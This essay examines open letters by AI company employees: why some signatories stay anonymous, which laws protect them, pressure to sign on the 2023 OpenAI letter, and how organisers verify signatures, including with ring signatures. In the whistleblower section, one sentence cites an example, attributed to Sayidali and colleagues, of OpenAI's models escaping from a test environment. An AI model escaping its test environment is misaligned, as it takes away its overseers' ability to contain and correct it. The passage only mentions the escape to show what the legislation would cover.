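If fear of retaliation drives people to sign anonymously, letters that confront employers more directly should have more anonymous signatories. The three best-known letters from AI employees roughly fit this pattern. The figures for individual employers are counts of the entries in akrolsmir's saved copy of the Pacing list.

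| Letter | Signatories | Anonymous | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn (June 2024) | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| We Will Not Be Divided (early 2026) | More than 450 at first count | About half | About 50% |
| Pacing the Frontier (28 July 2026) | 1,134 | 267 | 24% |
| – Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| – Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| – Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| – OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| – Other companies | 18 | 3 | 17% |

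Right to Warn accused AI companies of silencing their staff. We Will Not Be Divided urged Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands, so its signatories might have worried about retaliation from both their employer and the government. Pacing the Frontier made its request to the government, and two of the companies endorsed it.

Google employees signed both of the larger letters, which allows a slightly better comparison. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that almost 400 of the 450 signatories came from Google. Even if every OpenAI signatory was anonymous, about 175 of the 400 Google signatories, or 44%, must have been anonymous too. On Pacing the Frontier, 35% of Google signatories were anonymous. Google employees were therefore more willing to give their names to the less confrontational letter, unless quite different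 people signed the two.

The figures for Anthropic don't fit as well. Its employees had the least to fear from their managers, yet 24% of them signed anonymously, against 18% at Meta, where signing looked riskier. Some of those 128 people may have wanted to avoid journalists or online abuse. Others may have been thinking of a future employer, or may not like having their names on public lists.

The anonymous share also leaves out anyone too frightened to sign at all. Suppose that 100 people at each of two companies agree with a letter. At the first, 80 sign by name and 20 anonymously. At the second, 32 sign by name, 8 sign anonymously, and 60 don't sign because they are too worried to trust even the organiser. Both companies have an anonymous share of 20%, although fear kept most of the people who agree at the second from signing. Meta's low share may be partly due to the same fear, since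 only 62 of its employees signed.

These shares therefore suggest fear but don't measure it. An organiser could learn more by asking anonymous signatories to tick a reason, such as "my employer", "my immigration status" or "general privacy", and publishing the totals. The totals would still leave out people who didn't sign at all. The best evidence that fear silences people comes from other settings, such as the change in voting on Chile's landed estates after the government introduced a secret ballot.

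### Which laws protect a signatory

Employers in most of the United States can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid, including an opinion. To challenge a dismissal, a signatory therefore has to find a law that protects signing.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 comes closest to protecting signatories. It protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they belong to a union, and signing a joint letter is plainly acting together. But it doesn't cover independent contractors, managers who set company policy, or supervisors, meaning people who can use their own judgement to hire, fire, discipline or direct others. The Pacing list contains several research managers and at least one consultant, so the law probably doesn't cover some of the best-informed signatories.

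Legal protection also depends on the letter's subject. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees may appeal to the public and to legislators about their interests as employees, but that some causes are too remote from work to be protected. The SpaceX engineers complained about their chief executive's sexually charged posts, which they could connect to conditions at work. Amazon's staff wrote about AI and their jobs. A statement asking for international tools to slow AI development is further removed from work. A lawyer might argue that automating AI research threatens the researchers' own jobs, but the signatories mostly gave other reasons. Even a worker with a strong case can expect only reinstatement and back pay, since the NLRB generally can't impose punitive damages or hold executives personally liable.

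California law may offer more protection. The state's Labor Code forbids employers to control their employees' political activities or to influence them by threatening dismissal. In 1979 the California Supreme Court ruled that these activities include supporting a cause as well as a candidate. Asking the US government to prepare for slowing down AI looks very much like supporting a political cause, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. A dismissed employee would still have to show that signing was the reason, which is difficult if the company cites another, such as a breach of its confidentiality rules.

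British law gives Google DeepMind's staff in London another kind of protection. An employer generally needs a fair reason to dismiss someone who has worked for it for two years. The two-year minimum doesn't apply if the employee is dismissed for their political opinions.

### Why whistleblower laws may not cover an opinion

Legislators have written new protections for AI employees, but they had a different situation in mind. The whistleblower rules in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protect an employee who meets several conditions:

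- Their job must involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- They must disclose information to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or can investigate the problem.
- They must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

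A recruiter at Anthropic who signed Pacing the Frontier fails the first condition. An engineer who works on safety would meet it, but signing the statement reveals nothing about what Anthropic has done. It expresses a view about what the government should do, and its audience is the public, which isn't on the list of protected recipients. Oddly, this law protects an engineer who sends the attorney general confidential evidence of danger but not one who signs a public statement containing no secrets.

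SB 53 does help with other kinds of speech. It forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, which is part of what the Right to Warn signatories wanted. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the catastrophic threshold is too high. They add that most state whistleblower laws, though not New York's, protect only people who report a breach of the law, while many of the dangers that worry AI employees are still legal.

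The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would lower the threshold for protection by covering people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if it falls short of a catastrophe. Legisletter's *S. 1792* says that workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, and that those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay.

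In the example Sayidali and colleagues give, the bill would have helped an employee who warned the government about the test environment before OpenAI's models escaped from it. It would do much less for signatories. It again protects only disclosures to officials and managers, and an opinion about AI policy doesn't usually identify a specific danger. If a signatory added a comment describing an unsafe practice at a particular company, it might contain the right kind of information, but it would still have gone to the public.

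Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending, after Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections that also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That route had also stalled. A Senate vote in July to begin debating the defence bill failed by 50 to 46, for reasons unrelated to AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

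A law that covered signatories directly would need to protect opinions about AI risk no matter who hears them, though it could still let companies act against people who reveal trade secrets. It would protect a signature on Pacing the Frontier, but it wouldn't settle a case like that of Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in which the company says the offence was mishandling information.

### Workers on visas

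Signatories whose visas depend on their employer can lose the right to stay in the country if they are dismissed. In the US, a researcher on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after a dismissal to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. A recruiter or junior engineer may find this harder than a well-known AI researcher would. Someone partway through an application for permanent residence may also have to restart parts of it with a new employer.

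A large part of the AI workforce comes from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had a first degree from China, slightly more than had one from the United States. Many have since become permanent residents or citizens, so the figure overstates how many depend on a visa.

The government can also act directly against foreign signatories. In March 2025 US immigration officers arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, after the State Department revoked her visa. A year earlier she and three others had put their names to an article in the student newspaper that criticised the university's response to the war in Gaza. Another 32 graduate students supported the article, but the newspaper didn't print their names. Officials accused her of supporting Hamas, but the government memo on her visa cited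 the article, and the public record contains little other evidence. She spent about six weeks in detention before a judge ordered her release.

Öztürk's case concerned Gaza, and no similar case over an AI letter is known, but it shows that a signed opinion can lead to detention. Employees who signed We Will Not Be Divided were opposing the Pentagon while it was threatening Anthropic, so a visa holder among them could reasonably have worried about retaliation from the government as well as from Google. Pacing the Frontier carried less risk of this kind because it asked for government help. At least one signatory, Christian Ryan of Anthropic, gave a full name and began a public comment "As a foreign national".

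### How far anonymity helps

Withholding names protects signatories well against strangers, future employers who search the internet, and officials who don't have the organiser's records. It protects them less well against a determined employer. SpaceX allegedly interrogated its staff, and OpenAI asked three researchers to unlock their phones. A careless remark could also identify an anonymous signatory.

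Anonymity can also make a retaliation case harder to win, because the employee usually has to show that the employer knew about the protected activity. If the signature was secret, a manager who had found out informally could deny knowing about it, and the employee might be unable to disprove that. A public signature at least establishes when the employer could have known.

Publicity also sometimes protects people. OpenAI backed down over Kokotajlo's shares because journalists wrote about the exit terms, and twenty members of Congress wrote in support of three dismissed researchers whose names were public. The dismissal of an anonymous signatory would be unlikely to draw the same response. But the three researchers had not got their jobs back by the end of October, despite the letter from Congress and the press coverage.

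How much readers lose when a name is missing depends on the letter. Pacing the Frontier had so many well-known names that its anonymous signatures hardly weakened it. Anonymity mattered more for Right to Warn, because the four signatories still working at OpenAI withheld their names, and they knew the most about conditions there. But the letter did identify them as OpenAI employees, which was the most important fact about them. If the organisers had insisted on names, probably no current OpenAI employees would have signed.

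When a letter states an opinion, each signatory seems the right person to decide whether to be named, since the harm falls on them and readers can give less weight to anonymous signatures. Before signatories choose, organisers should tell them that an employer may find out anyway. Someone with a strong legal claim, no visa at risk and a manager who already suspects them may be safer signing by name.

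## Pressure to sign when the list is visible

Some employees fear the consequences of not signing. If colleagues and managers can read the list, some people will probably sign just to avoid being missing from it, and the list will then overstate support. When SpaceX fired people over the 2022 letter, its management claimed that employees had felt pressured to sign, though a company has an obvious motive to say this. The best-documented case at an AI company is the letter that nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023.

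### From 505 signatures to 747

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he then resigned. By Sunday night the board had chosen its second interim chief executive in three days, and Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who followed them.

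Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces text messages that Altman exchanged that evening with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He asked whether the team should send the board a letter, and she answered that the directors didn't care if everyone quit. Around midnight he suggested "a petition of everyone saying they will quit and join". Altman, who had the most to gain from the letter, therefore encouraged it, although staff may already have been planning one.

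On Monday 505 employees wrote to OpenAI's directors, calling them "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". The New Republic's *The (Open)AI Apocalypse is Here* reports that they threatened to join Microsoft "imminently" unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman got their jobs back. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* quotes another sentence that makes the threat less firm, in which the signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign".

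The number of signatures rose all day, and The Decoder (2023) took its running totals from posts by two employees, Lilian Weng and Will Depue. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* reported that 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed by the end of the day. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped fire Altman and whom staff had been pressing to change his mind.

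| Signatures | Source | Share of 770 staff | Staff not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 505 | The New Republic | 66% | 265 |
| About 650 | Weng, in The Decoder | 84% | About 120 |
| 730 | Depue, in The Decoder | 95% | 40 |
| 747 | The Irish Times | 97% | 23 |

Altman was back in charge within days. Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had fired him, kept his seat, so the board never fully met the demands, but the staff stayed.

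Most signatories also stood to lose money. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading an offer to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and Fortune (2023) called it "as good as dead" unless Altman returned.

### Whether they meant it

In December 2023 Business Insider interviewed current and former employees about the letter. A former employee who was still in touch with staff called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). Another person said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* relies on the same interviews for its claim that some staff felt pressured to sign. Both articles therefore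 depend on the same unnamed people, and the one who spoke of a bluff had already left the company.

Employees may also have been bluffing only about joining Microsoft, not about leaving. Sohail reports that Microsoft had promised only verbally to match salaries, and that staff doubted it would replace their shares, worth about $2 million over four years in a typical package. DailyAI also reports that employees were ready to leave for other AI start-ups, which is believable because rivals spent the Monday trying to recruit them.

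Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI when the letter circulated, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he hadn't signed it "despite pressure to do so", though he didn't describe the pressure. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, thought fear had played a large part. In an interview reproduced in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she said staff had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid of what he would do if he returned. She also said staff heard early on that they could either have Altman back without conditions or see the company destroyed. Her account of what employees felt is weaker evidence than Aschenbrenner's because she was on the losing side and wasn't an employee, although some staff had confided in her.

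Other signatories insisted that the support was real. The research scientist Noam Brown wrote that everyone at OpenAI was united and that "This is not a civil war", a post that AP quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil*. There were good reasons to be angry with the board. It had removed a successful chief executive without giving staff a proper explanation, and according to the letter it had told the company's leaders that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. Even Aschenbrenner thought that the directors should probably resign because they had lost the employees' trust. He objected to the letter because, in his view, it didn't call for an independent board. (It did ask for two independent directors, so he presumably wanted something stronger.)

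Bret Taylor, who became chair of the new board, answered Toner by pointing out that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. This doesn't address her argument, which was about why people signed, not how many did. But her argument doesn't show that they secretly wanted Altman gone. An employee who signed to save a share sale sincerely wanted him back, even if not for the reasons in the letter.

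### Readers look for the missing names

As the list grew, it became harder to stay off it unnoticed. When the total was 505, 265 employees hadn't signed. By the evening only 23 were left, few enough for a manager to list by name.

Outsiders could also check who had not signed. When about 700 people had signed, readers of an online forum compared the list with the ten names on an OpenAI paper about using one language model to explain the parts of another. One of the ten had left the company, and only five of the other nine had signed, compared with about 90% of all staff. If each of the nine had independently had a 90% chance of signing, five or fewer would have signed less than 1% of the time. That suggests the team was less keen on the letter, though the readers had picked a team that interested them, colleagues influence each other, and some of the four may have signed later that day. Another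 reader misread a comment about one author's name and thought somebody had falsified the list. Strangers were guessing at four people's loyalty from their missing names, which could easily mislead. One of the four, Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety research, posted on 20 November that he thought the board should resign.

Aschenbrenner said the two most senior people who didn't sign were Andrej Karpathy and Leike. Both had left OpenAI by the time of the interview, and the company had fired Aschenbrenner that spring. He said that before he was fired, a lawyer asked him what he was doing during the board crisis. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information, but he thought a security memo he had written was a major factor. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, suggested that people who disliked the company's direction may have chosen to leave, but that employees who saw the non-signatories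 frozen out would draw a darker conclusion. Two signatories also left, Sutskever in the same week as Leike and Murati a few months later.

An open call to the world doesn't create this pressure. More than 134,000 people have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and readers can infer almost nothing from the absence of a particular engineer, who may never have heard of it. As with companies, a missing name is informative only if the person had a real chance to sign and most of their peers did. Pacing the Frontier reached staff at several companies, but even at Anthropic, where the chief executive signed, thousands of employees, about nine in ten, didn't.

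### Public answers and private opinions

Psychologists have measured how far people change an answer when others can hear it. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) describes a version of his test with 101 psychology students. Each student made 36 judgements, and on 24 of them the other three group members chose the wrong line. Some students answered aloud, face to face with three accomplices. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, so nobody could tell who had given which answer.

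Students who answered face to face followed the group into error an average of 7.1 times out of 24, compared with 5.9 times for those who answered anonymously. Anonymity removed only about a sixth of the errors, and even that estimate is rough because each condition had only about a dozen students. Deutsch and Gerard explained the remaining errors partly by distinguishing normative influence, where people conform to win others' approval, from informational influence, where they treat others' answers as evidence. An OpenAI employee who saw 500 colleagues' names could have honestly concluded that the board was in the wrong. The employee's signature would then be sincere but would add little evidence beyond the first 500.

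Shared rewards had a much larger effect. Deutsch and Gerard told some of the anonymous groups that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. Students in these groups made an average of 12.5 errors, more than twice as many as the other anonymous students, even though following the others' wrong answers made their group less likely to win. Judging lines among strangers is very different from deciding whether to threaten one's employer, but OpenAI's staff had a far bigger shared reward in the share sale.

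Students who wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's made far fewer errors, even when they knew they would throw the paper away. An organiser can copy this by letting people read a letter and decide whether to sign before showing them who else has.

The economist Timur Kuran described the same problem for political opinions in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He called it preference falsification, which means that people express a view they don't hold because of the social pressure they expect. In his account, people deciding what to say in public weigh the effect on the outcome, the effect on their reputation, and the satisfaction of being honest. One more signature after the first 700 hardly affects the outcome, so the decision to sign depends mostly on reputation and honesty.

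Kuran also explained why the number of signatories can depend on small differences between people. Suppose that ten employees each sign once enough others have done so. The first needs no other signatures, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to nine for the tenth, so all ten sign. If the second employee is slightly more cautious and waits for two signatures, the process stops after one. The ten people hold almost the same opinions in both cases, but a reader would see unanimity in one and a single outlier in the other.

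In January 1977, Czechoslovakia's communist government pressured people to sign a declaration against Charter 77, in which a few hundred citizens had asked the state to respect human rights. The government gathered well-known artists in Prague's National Theatre to endorse the declaration, and the party newspaper printed the names of thousands who signed. Many had never had a chance to read the Charter, which the authorities refused to publish.

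Kuran's theory is hard to apply because sincere unanimity looks the same as false unanimity. Telling them apart requires separate evidence of what people think in private, and no one has published an anonymous survey of OpenAI's staff from that week.

### Union cards and secret ballots

American labour law has dealt with pressure to sign for decades. Workers who want a union sign cards, and if a majority sign, the employer may recognise the union. Otherwise the National Labor Relations Board can hold a secret ballot once 30% have signed.

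The best argument for a secret ballot is that workers often sign a card in front of the colleague who asked them to, and that colleague knows who refused. Cards can also mislead other workers. In *NLRB v. Savair* (1973), a union had offered to waive its joining fee for workers who signed before the election. It won by 22 votes to 20. The Supreme Court objected that the offer let the union "buy endorsements and paint a false portrait of employee support". Unions know that cards overstate their vote. A 1989 survey by the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, found that unions had a better than even chance of winning only where at least three quarters of the workers had signed.

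Supporters of cards reply that the gap appears because employers use the weeks before a ballot to change workers' minds. Kate Bronfenbrenner's *No Holds Barred* (2009) examined 1,004 union elections held between 1999 and 2003 and found that employers threatened to close the workplace in 57% of them and fired workers in 34%. Its figures come largely from union organisers, who are hardly neutral, but workers also reported pressure from management. In a survey of 430 workers by Adrienne Eaton and Jill Kriesky (2009), 46% of those in election campaigns reported such pressure, against 23% in card campaigns. Fewer than one in twenty of those who signed a card with an organiser present said this had made them feel pressured.

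British Columbia switched from union cards to compulsory ballots in 1984 and back again in 1993. Chris Riddell (2004) found that unions' success rate fell by about 19 percentage points under ballots and recovered by about as much afterwards. The drop might reflect reluctant workers feeling free to vote no. But Riddell also found that employers' opposition was about twice as effective under ballots, which suggests that the delay before the vote caused much of the drop. Holding a secret ballot within a few days is a fairly good way to protect workers from pressure to sign while limiting employers' time to campaign. Ontario generally holds its votes within five working days.

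The comparison with union drives makes the OpenAI letter look worse as a measure of opinion. In a union drive, colleagues usually push a worker to support the union and the employer pushes against it. At OpenAI, colleagues, senior managers and Sam Altman, who was likely to return as chief executive, all wanted employees to sign.

### What a high count establishes

The 747 signatures were good evidence that hardly anyone at OpenAI would defend the board in public. They were weaker evidence that staff wanted Altman back, although the board's conduct and the share sale make it likely that a large majority did. They couldn't show that 747 people thought the directors incompetent or would have gone to Microsoft. The directors seem to have understood that the threat to leave might not be real, since The Irish Times reported that they were prepared to test it.

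The order of the signatures is weak evidence of who signed reluctantly. People who signed before the outcome was clear took a greater risk than the last 242, who signed after two thirds of their colleagues had. Some of the 242 may have signed late only because they were asleep when the letter began to circulate.

The direction of the pressure matters more. The seven people who signed *A Right to Warn* by name had no boss to please by signing, so each of their signatures is probably better evidence of the signer's beliefs than a typical signature on the OpenAI letter.

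An organiser who wants to know what a workforce thinks could run a secret poll alongside the letter and publish both results. OpenAI had 770 employees, so its staff could have done this in an afternoon. A poll showing 70% in favour would have given the directors a more accurate picture of staff opinion, but it would also have greatly weakened the threat from Altman's supporters, who therefore had little reason to run one.

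## How signatures are checked, named and anonymous

Open letters sometimes list people who never signed them. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter listed Bill Gates and Sam Altman near the top of its signatories, though neither had signed it.

### False names on the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute had shown its letter to journalists under an embargo. According to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), somebody shared the letter on social media too early, and people then "incorrectly and maliciously" added names. New names seem to have gone straight onto the public list, with staff deleting false ones as they noticed them.

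Altman's name was especially misleading because it suggested that the head of OpenAI wanted his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's vice-president, told Gorrell in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that both signatures were fake and that staff had removed them and tightened their checks. Altman's name then reappeared after the embargo ended, and "Ja Rule", the name of a rapper, turned up at the top of the list. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reports that the names of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, were also false. LeCun said on Twitter that he didn't support the letter.

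The false names also made people doubt the real ones. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that they were shocked by some of the names and "didn't trust any of it". A Reuters reporter had to confirm separately that Elon Musk had signed, and the institute's president vouched for Yoshua Bengio's signature. When the public list had more than 1,100 names, the institute stopped adding new ones until it had caught up on its checks.

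The Future of Life Institute now checks every signature through email confirmation, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. It also marks some signatures "verified", which means it has been in direct contact with the person or links to the person's own public statement that they signed.

These checks catch different errors. A confirmation link shows that whoever filled in the form can read mail at the address they gave, so a prankster can't use LeCun's real address but can open a new account in his name. A duplicate filter catches someone who signs twice from one address but may miss someone who uses two. A human reviewer should catch an implausible signature, such as Xi Jinping's. Direct contact is much more reliable if the organiser finds the person's contact details independently. The link to a public statement is the only one of these checks that readers can repeat themselves.

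Careful checking takes time and loses some genuine signatures. The Center for AI Safety built a system to confirm work email addresses two months before it published its extinction statement. Some supporters overlooked the confirmation message, so staff made it more noticeable. Staff also had to assess submissions from addresses that they couldn't confidently connect to a person. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eventually collected 31,810 signatures, far too many to contact everyone directly, and its page gives an address for reporting signatures added in error.

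Organisers can rely on people to report forged names because the person impersonated has a reason to complain. LeCun could see his own name and object, and so could anyone who knew his views. Nobody has a reason to report a forged "Anonymous", so an organiser who accepts anonymous signatures has to catch forgeries before publication.

### Checking the anonymous half of We Will Not Be Divided

In late February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff signed the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" to keep their companies' models out of domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. Axios counted more than 200 signatures on the first Thursday evening, and Fortune put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March.

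The organisers worked for neither company and said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. This protected them from being fired over the letter, but it also meant that they couldn't look people up in a staff directory. They described their procedure on the letter's website:

1. A person who wants to sign proves that they work at Google or OpenAI, using either a work email address or a document.
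2. The organisers check the proof. If the person wants to be anonymous, only one organiser sees it.
3. The signature appears on the public page, either with a name or as "Anonymous", next to the employer.
4. The organisers delete the personal data within 24 hours, which leaves only the public entry.

Having one reviewer limits the number of people who could leak a name or be pressured into revealing it. It also means nobody else can catch that reviewer's mistakes. The deletion rule protects signatories against a later hack or subpoena, but not against one within the first day.

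The organisers also published a log of their errors. They counted two people twice. Someone who worked at neither company also got a false signature onto the page, and the organisers removed it in under ten minutes. Three errors among nearly 900 signatures, or about one in 300, is a good record. Publishing the errors also makes the rest of the list more believable, although the log can include only those that somebody noticed.

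Deleting the data makes double signing harder to notice. A Google engineer might sign anonymously on Thursday with a work email address, then again the next Tuesday with a photograph of a payslip. By then the organisers have deleted Thursday's data, so they can't tell that the engineer has already signed. If the engineer had signed by name both times, the name would appear on the page twice.

The organisers could keep a "hash" of each address, a code that is easy to compute from the address but practically impossible to reverse. Two signatures from the same address would have the same hash. But work addresses are easy to guess. If Google obtained the hashes, it could compute one for each of its nearly 200,000 staff addresses in about a second and look for matches. Mixing a secret number into every hash would prevent this, but only if the organisers kept the number safe and destroyed it after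 collecting signatures.

A few duplicate signatures hardly matter on an open letter. If half of the 900 signatures are anonymous and one in twenty of those is a repeat, the true total is about 20 lower, which doesn't change what the letter means. Duplicates would matter far more in a vote, or if reaching a certain number of signatures triggered some action.

Readers have to take the organisers' word that the anonymous signatures are real. The claim would be more credible if an outsider, such as a journalist or a lawyer, checked the proof behind a random sample of them before it was deleted. If one in ten anonymous signatures were false, a sample of 30 would include at least one false signature about 96% of the time. The organisers would need to warn people before they signed that an outsider might see their proof.

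### Whom a signatory has to trust

Anonymous signatories have to trust the organisers to be honest and careful, and to delete what they promised to delete. One reason for organisers to publish their own names is that signatories can then look them up.

Signatories also have to trust the host, which is any company whose servers run the website or store the sign-up form. The host's backups and logs may survive after the organiser deletes the data, and a court can order the host to hand them over. The host may also be the signatories' employer. If an organiser used a Google form to collect signatures from Google staff, they would be relying on Google's internal rules about who may look at customers' files.

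The employer may also see the check itself. Nora Trapp worked on this problem in 2025 at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab with Psst, a non-profit that helps whistleblowers. Trapp points out that employers have access to corporate email accounts, so a confirmation link sent to a work address can reveal what the employee is planning. Without reading any messages, a manager could search the mail server's records for the letter's domain and find nearly everybody who had asked for a link, including people who then changed their minds.

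A signatory can avoid this by photographing a badge or payslip with a personal phone and sending the picture over a home connection. The organiser then gets more personal data than an email address, perhaps including a face and an employee number. Image-generating AI has also made such documents much easier to fake, so the method that best hides a signatory from the employer also gives the organiser the weakest proof.

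### How a few details identify someone

Even if everyone handles the data properly, the published entry can identify an anonymous signatory, because details that each apply to many people may together apply to very few. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, date of birth and sex were together enough to single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle recalculated the share in 2006 as 63%.

The same thing can happen at work. For example, an organiser might publish more and more about one anonymous signatory at a hypothetical AI company with 8,000 employees.

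| What the entry shows | Employees who fit |
|---|---|
| Employer | 8,000 |
| Employer and job title ("research engineer") | 900 |
| Employer, job title and department | 70 |
| Employer, job title, department and team | 9 |

The manager of that team knows more than the entry shows. If two of the nine were on leave without internet access and a third signed the letter by name, six candidates remain. Suppose the manager also thinks one of the six, who often argues about safety in meetings, is five times as likely to have signed as any of the others. The manager would then put the probability that this person signed at 5 in 10, or 50%. The manager may be wrong, but the suspicion can also harm an employee who did not sign.

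A manager can sometimes identify anonymous signatories from the count alone. If a team has four members and the list shows four anonymous signatures from it, all four have signed.

The Amazon letter of November 2025 shows how much this risk can vary within one list. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, whose members had given their names in a 2020 climate protest, promised not to publish any this time. The group collected contact details to verify employment and send updates, promised not to share them, and said it would publish roles and departments only after 1,000 employees had signed. The list has since grown to 1,235.

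Dozens of the entries read only "SDE II", a grade of software development engineer that probably thousands of people hold. Many others read "Warehouse Associate" or similar. These signatories are about as safe as people on a published list can be.

Others revealed far more about themselves. One entry gives the signatory's job grade, the code and town of their warehouse, and how many years they have worked there. In another, a director named the executive in charge of their part of the company. Someone with access to Amazon's staff directory could probably identify both signatories within minutes.

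These people may not have minded, since the group had told them it would publish their roles. But the spelling and level of detail vary so much (one entry reads "Banista") that signatories probably typed their own descriptions, and some may not have thought about how few people fitted theirs. An organiser could avoid this by offering a menu of broad job types and leaving out the department when fewer than, say, 50 people share the same job type and department. Readers would still learn that engineers, managers and warehouse workers had all signed.

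Updates to a list also reveal roughly when people signed. The Amazon list had 1,039 entries on 1 December 2025, so anyone who saved a copy then can pick out the 196 or so added since. A manager who knows that a team first discussed the letter in mid-December can look for its members among only the later entries. Adding signatures in large batches and shuffling the whole list each time would make such comparisons much less useful.

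### Ring signatures

Cryptographers have a way to show that a message comes from someone in a group without revealing who. The method builds on ordinary digital signatures, which use a pair of very large numbers. The signer uses one, the secret key, to sign, and publishes the other, the public key, so that anyone can check the signature.

*How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) introduced the ring signature with the example of a cabinet member who wants to leak a story about the prime minister. An ordinary digital signature would prove that the story was authentic but identify the leaker, while an anonymous message would not prove that it was authentic. A ring signature has no manager, unlike the older group signature, which relies on a manager who can unmask any member and whom the prime minister might control.

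Suppose that Ana is one of 200 employees at an AI company, all of whom have public keys. She can sign a letter as follows:

1. She lists all 200 public keys, including her own. She doesn't need anyone's permission.
2. Each public key works as a scrambler. Anyone can use it to scramble a number, but only the owner of the matching secret key can undo the scrambling. Ana picks a random number for each of her 199 colleagues and scrambles it with that colleague's key.
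3. A formula based on the letter's text combines 200 scrambled numbers, one per employee, and has to end on the same value it started from. Ana has 199 of them, so only one value will work for hers.
4. She uses her secret key to find the number that scrambles to that value. She then publishes the starting value, the 200 public keys and the 200 unscrambled numbers.

To check the signature, a reader computes *y*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) for every employee, where *x*ᵢ is the number published for employee *i* and *g*ᵢ is that employee's scrambler. The signature is valid if *C*(*y*₁, …, *y*₂₀₀) = *v*, where *v* is the starting value and *C* is the formula that depends on the letter. Someone without any of the 200 secret keys has no practical way to make the equation hold. All 200 published numbers look equally random, so readers can only guess which one required a secret key, with a 1 in 200 chance of being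 right. Rivest and colleagues proved that this is true even for someone with unlimited computing power.

With keys of a common size, Ana's signature would take up about 100 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. The size grows with the group, so a signature covering all of Google's nearly 200,000 employees would take up about 100 megabytes. Later designs produce much smaller signatures.

A basic ring signature has a serious flaw for an open letter, because if Ana signs fifty times, readers can't distinguish her signatures from those of fifty different people. Liu, Wei and Wong (2004), in *Linkable Spontaneous Anonymous Group Signature for Ad Hoc Groups*, solved this with a linkable ring signature, where each signature carries a tag computed from the signatory's secret key and the list of possible signatories. Ana's fifty signatures would all have the same tag, so readers would count them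 once, without being able to trace the tag to her. The organiser has to fix the list before anyone signs, because adding one new employee would change everybody's tag.

Linking also makes the signature less private. Anyone who obtains Ana's secret key can recompute her tag and check whether it appears on the letter. This is a real danger if she keeps the key on a company laptop. An employer could also demand that all 200 employees compute and show their tags.

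If 60 of the 200 employees sign and readers see 60 different tags, they still can't tell which signature is Ana's, but they can put the chance that she signed at 30%, before they consider what they know about her. If 194 signed, the same share as on the 2023 OpenAI letter, the chance would be 97%, and cryptography can't lower it. A ring signature therefore protects people best when a minority signs, which is also when they are most likely to need protection.

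Several other problems would remain for Ana:

- A ring of 200 protects her only as well as the number of plausible signatories in it. If 150 of them work in sales and the letter shows detailed knowledge of model training, she is effectively one of 50.
- She still has to send the signature without revealing her internet address, so Rivest and colleagues assumed an anonymous channel.
- If the employer issues the keys, it may keep copies of the secret ones. It could then forge signatures or recompute tags.
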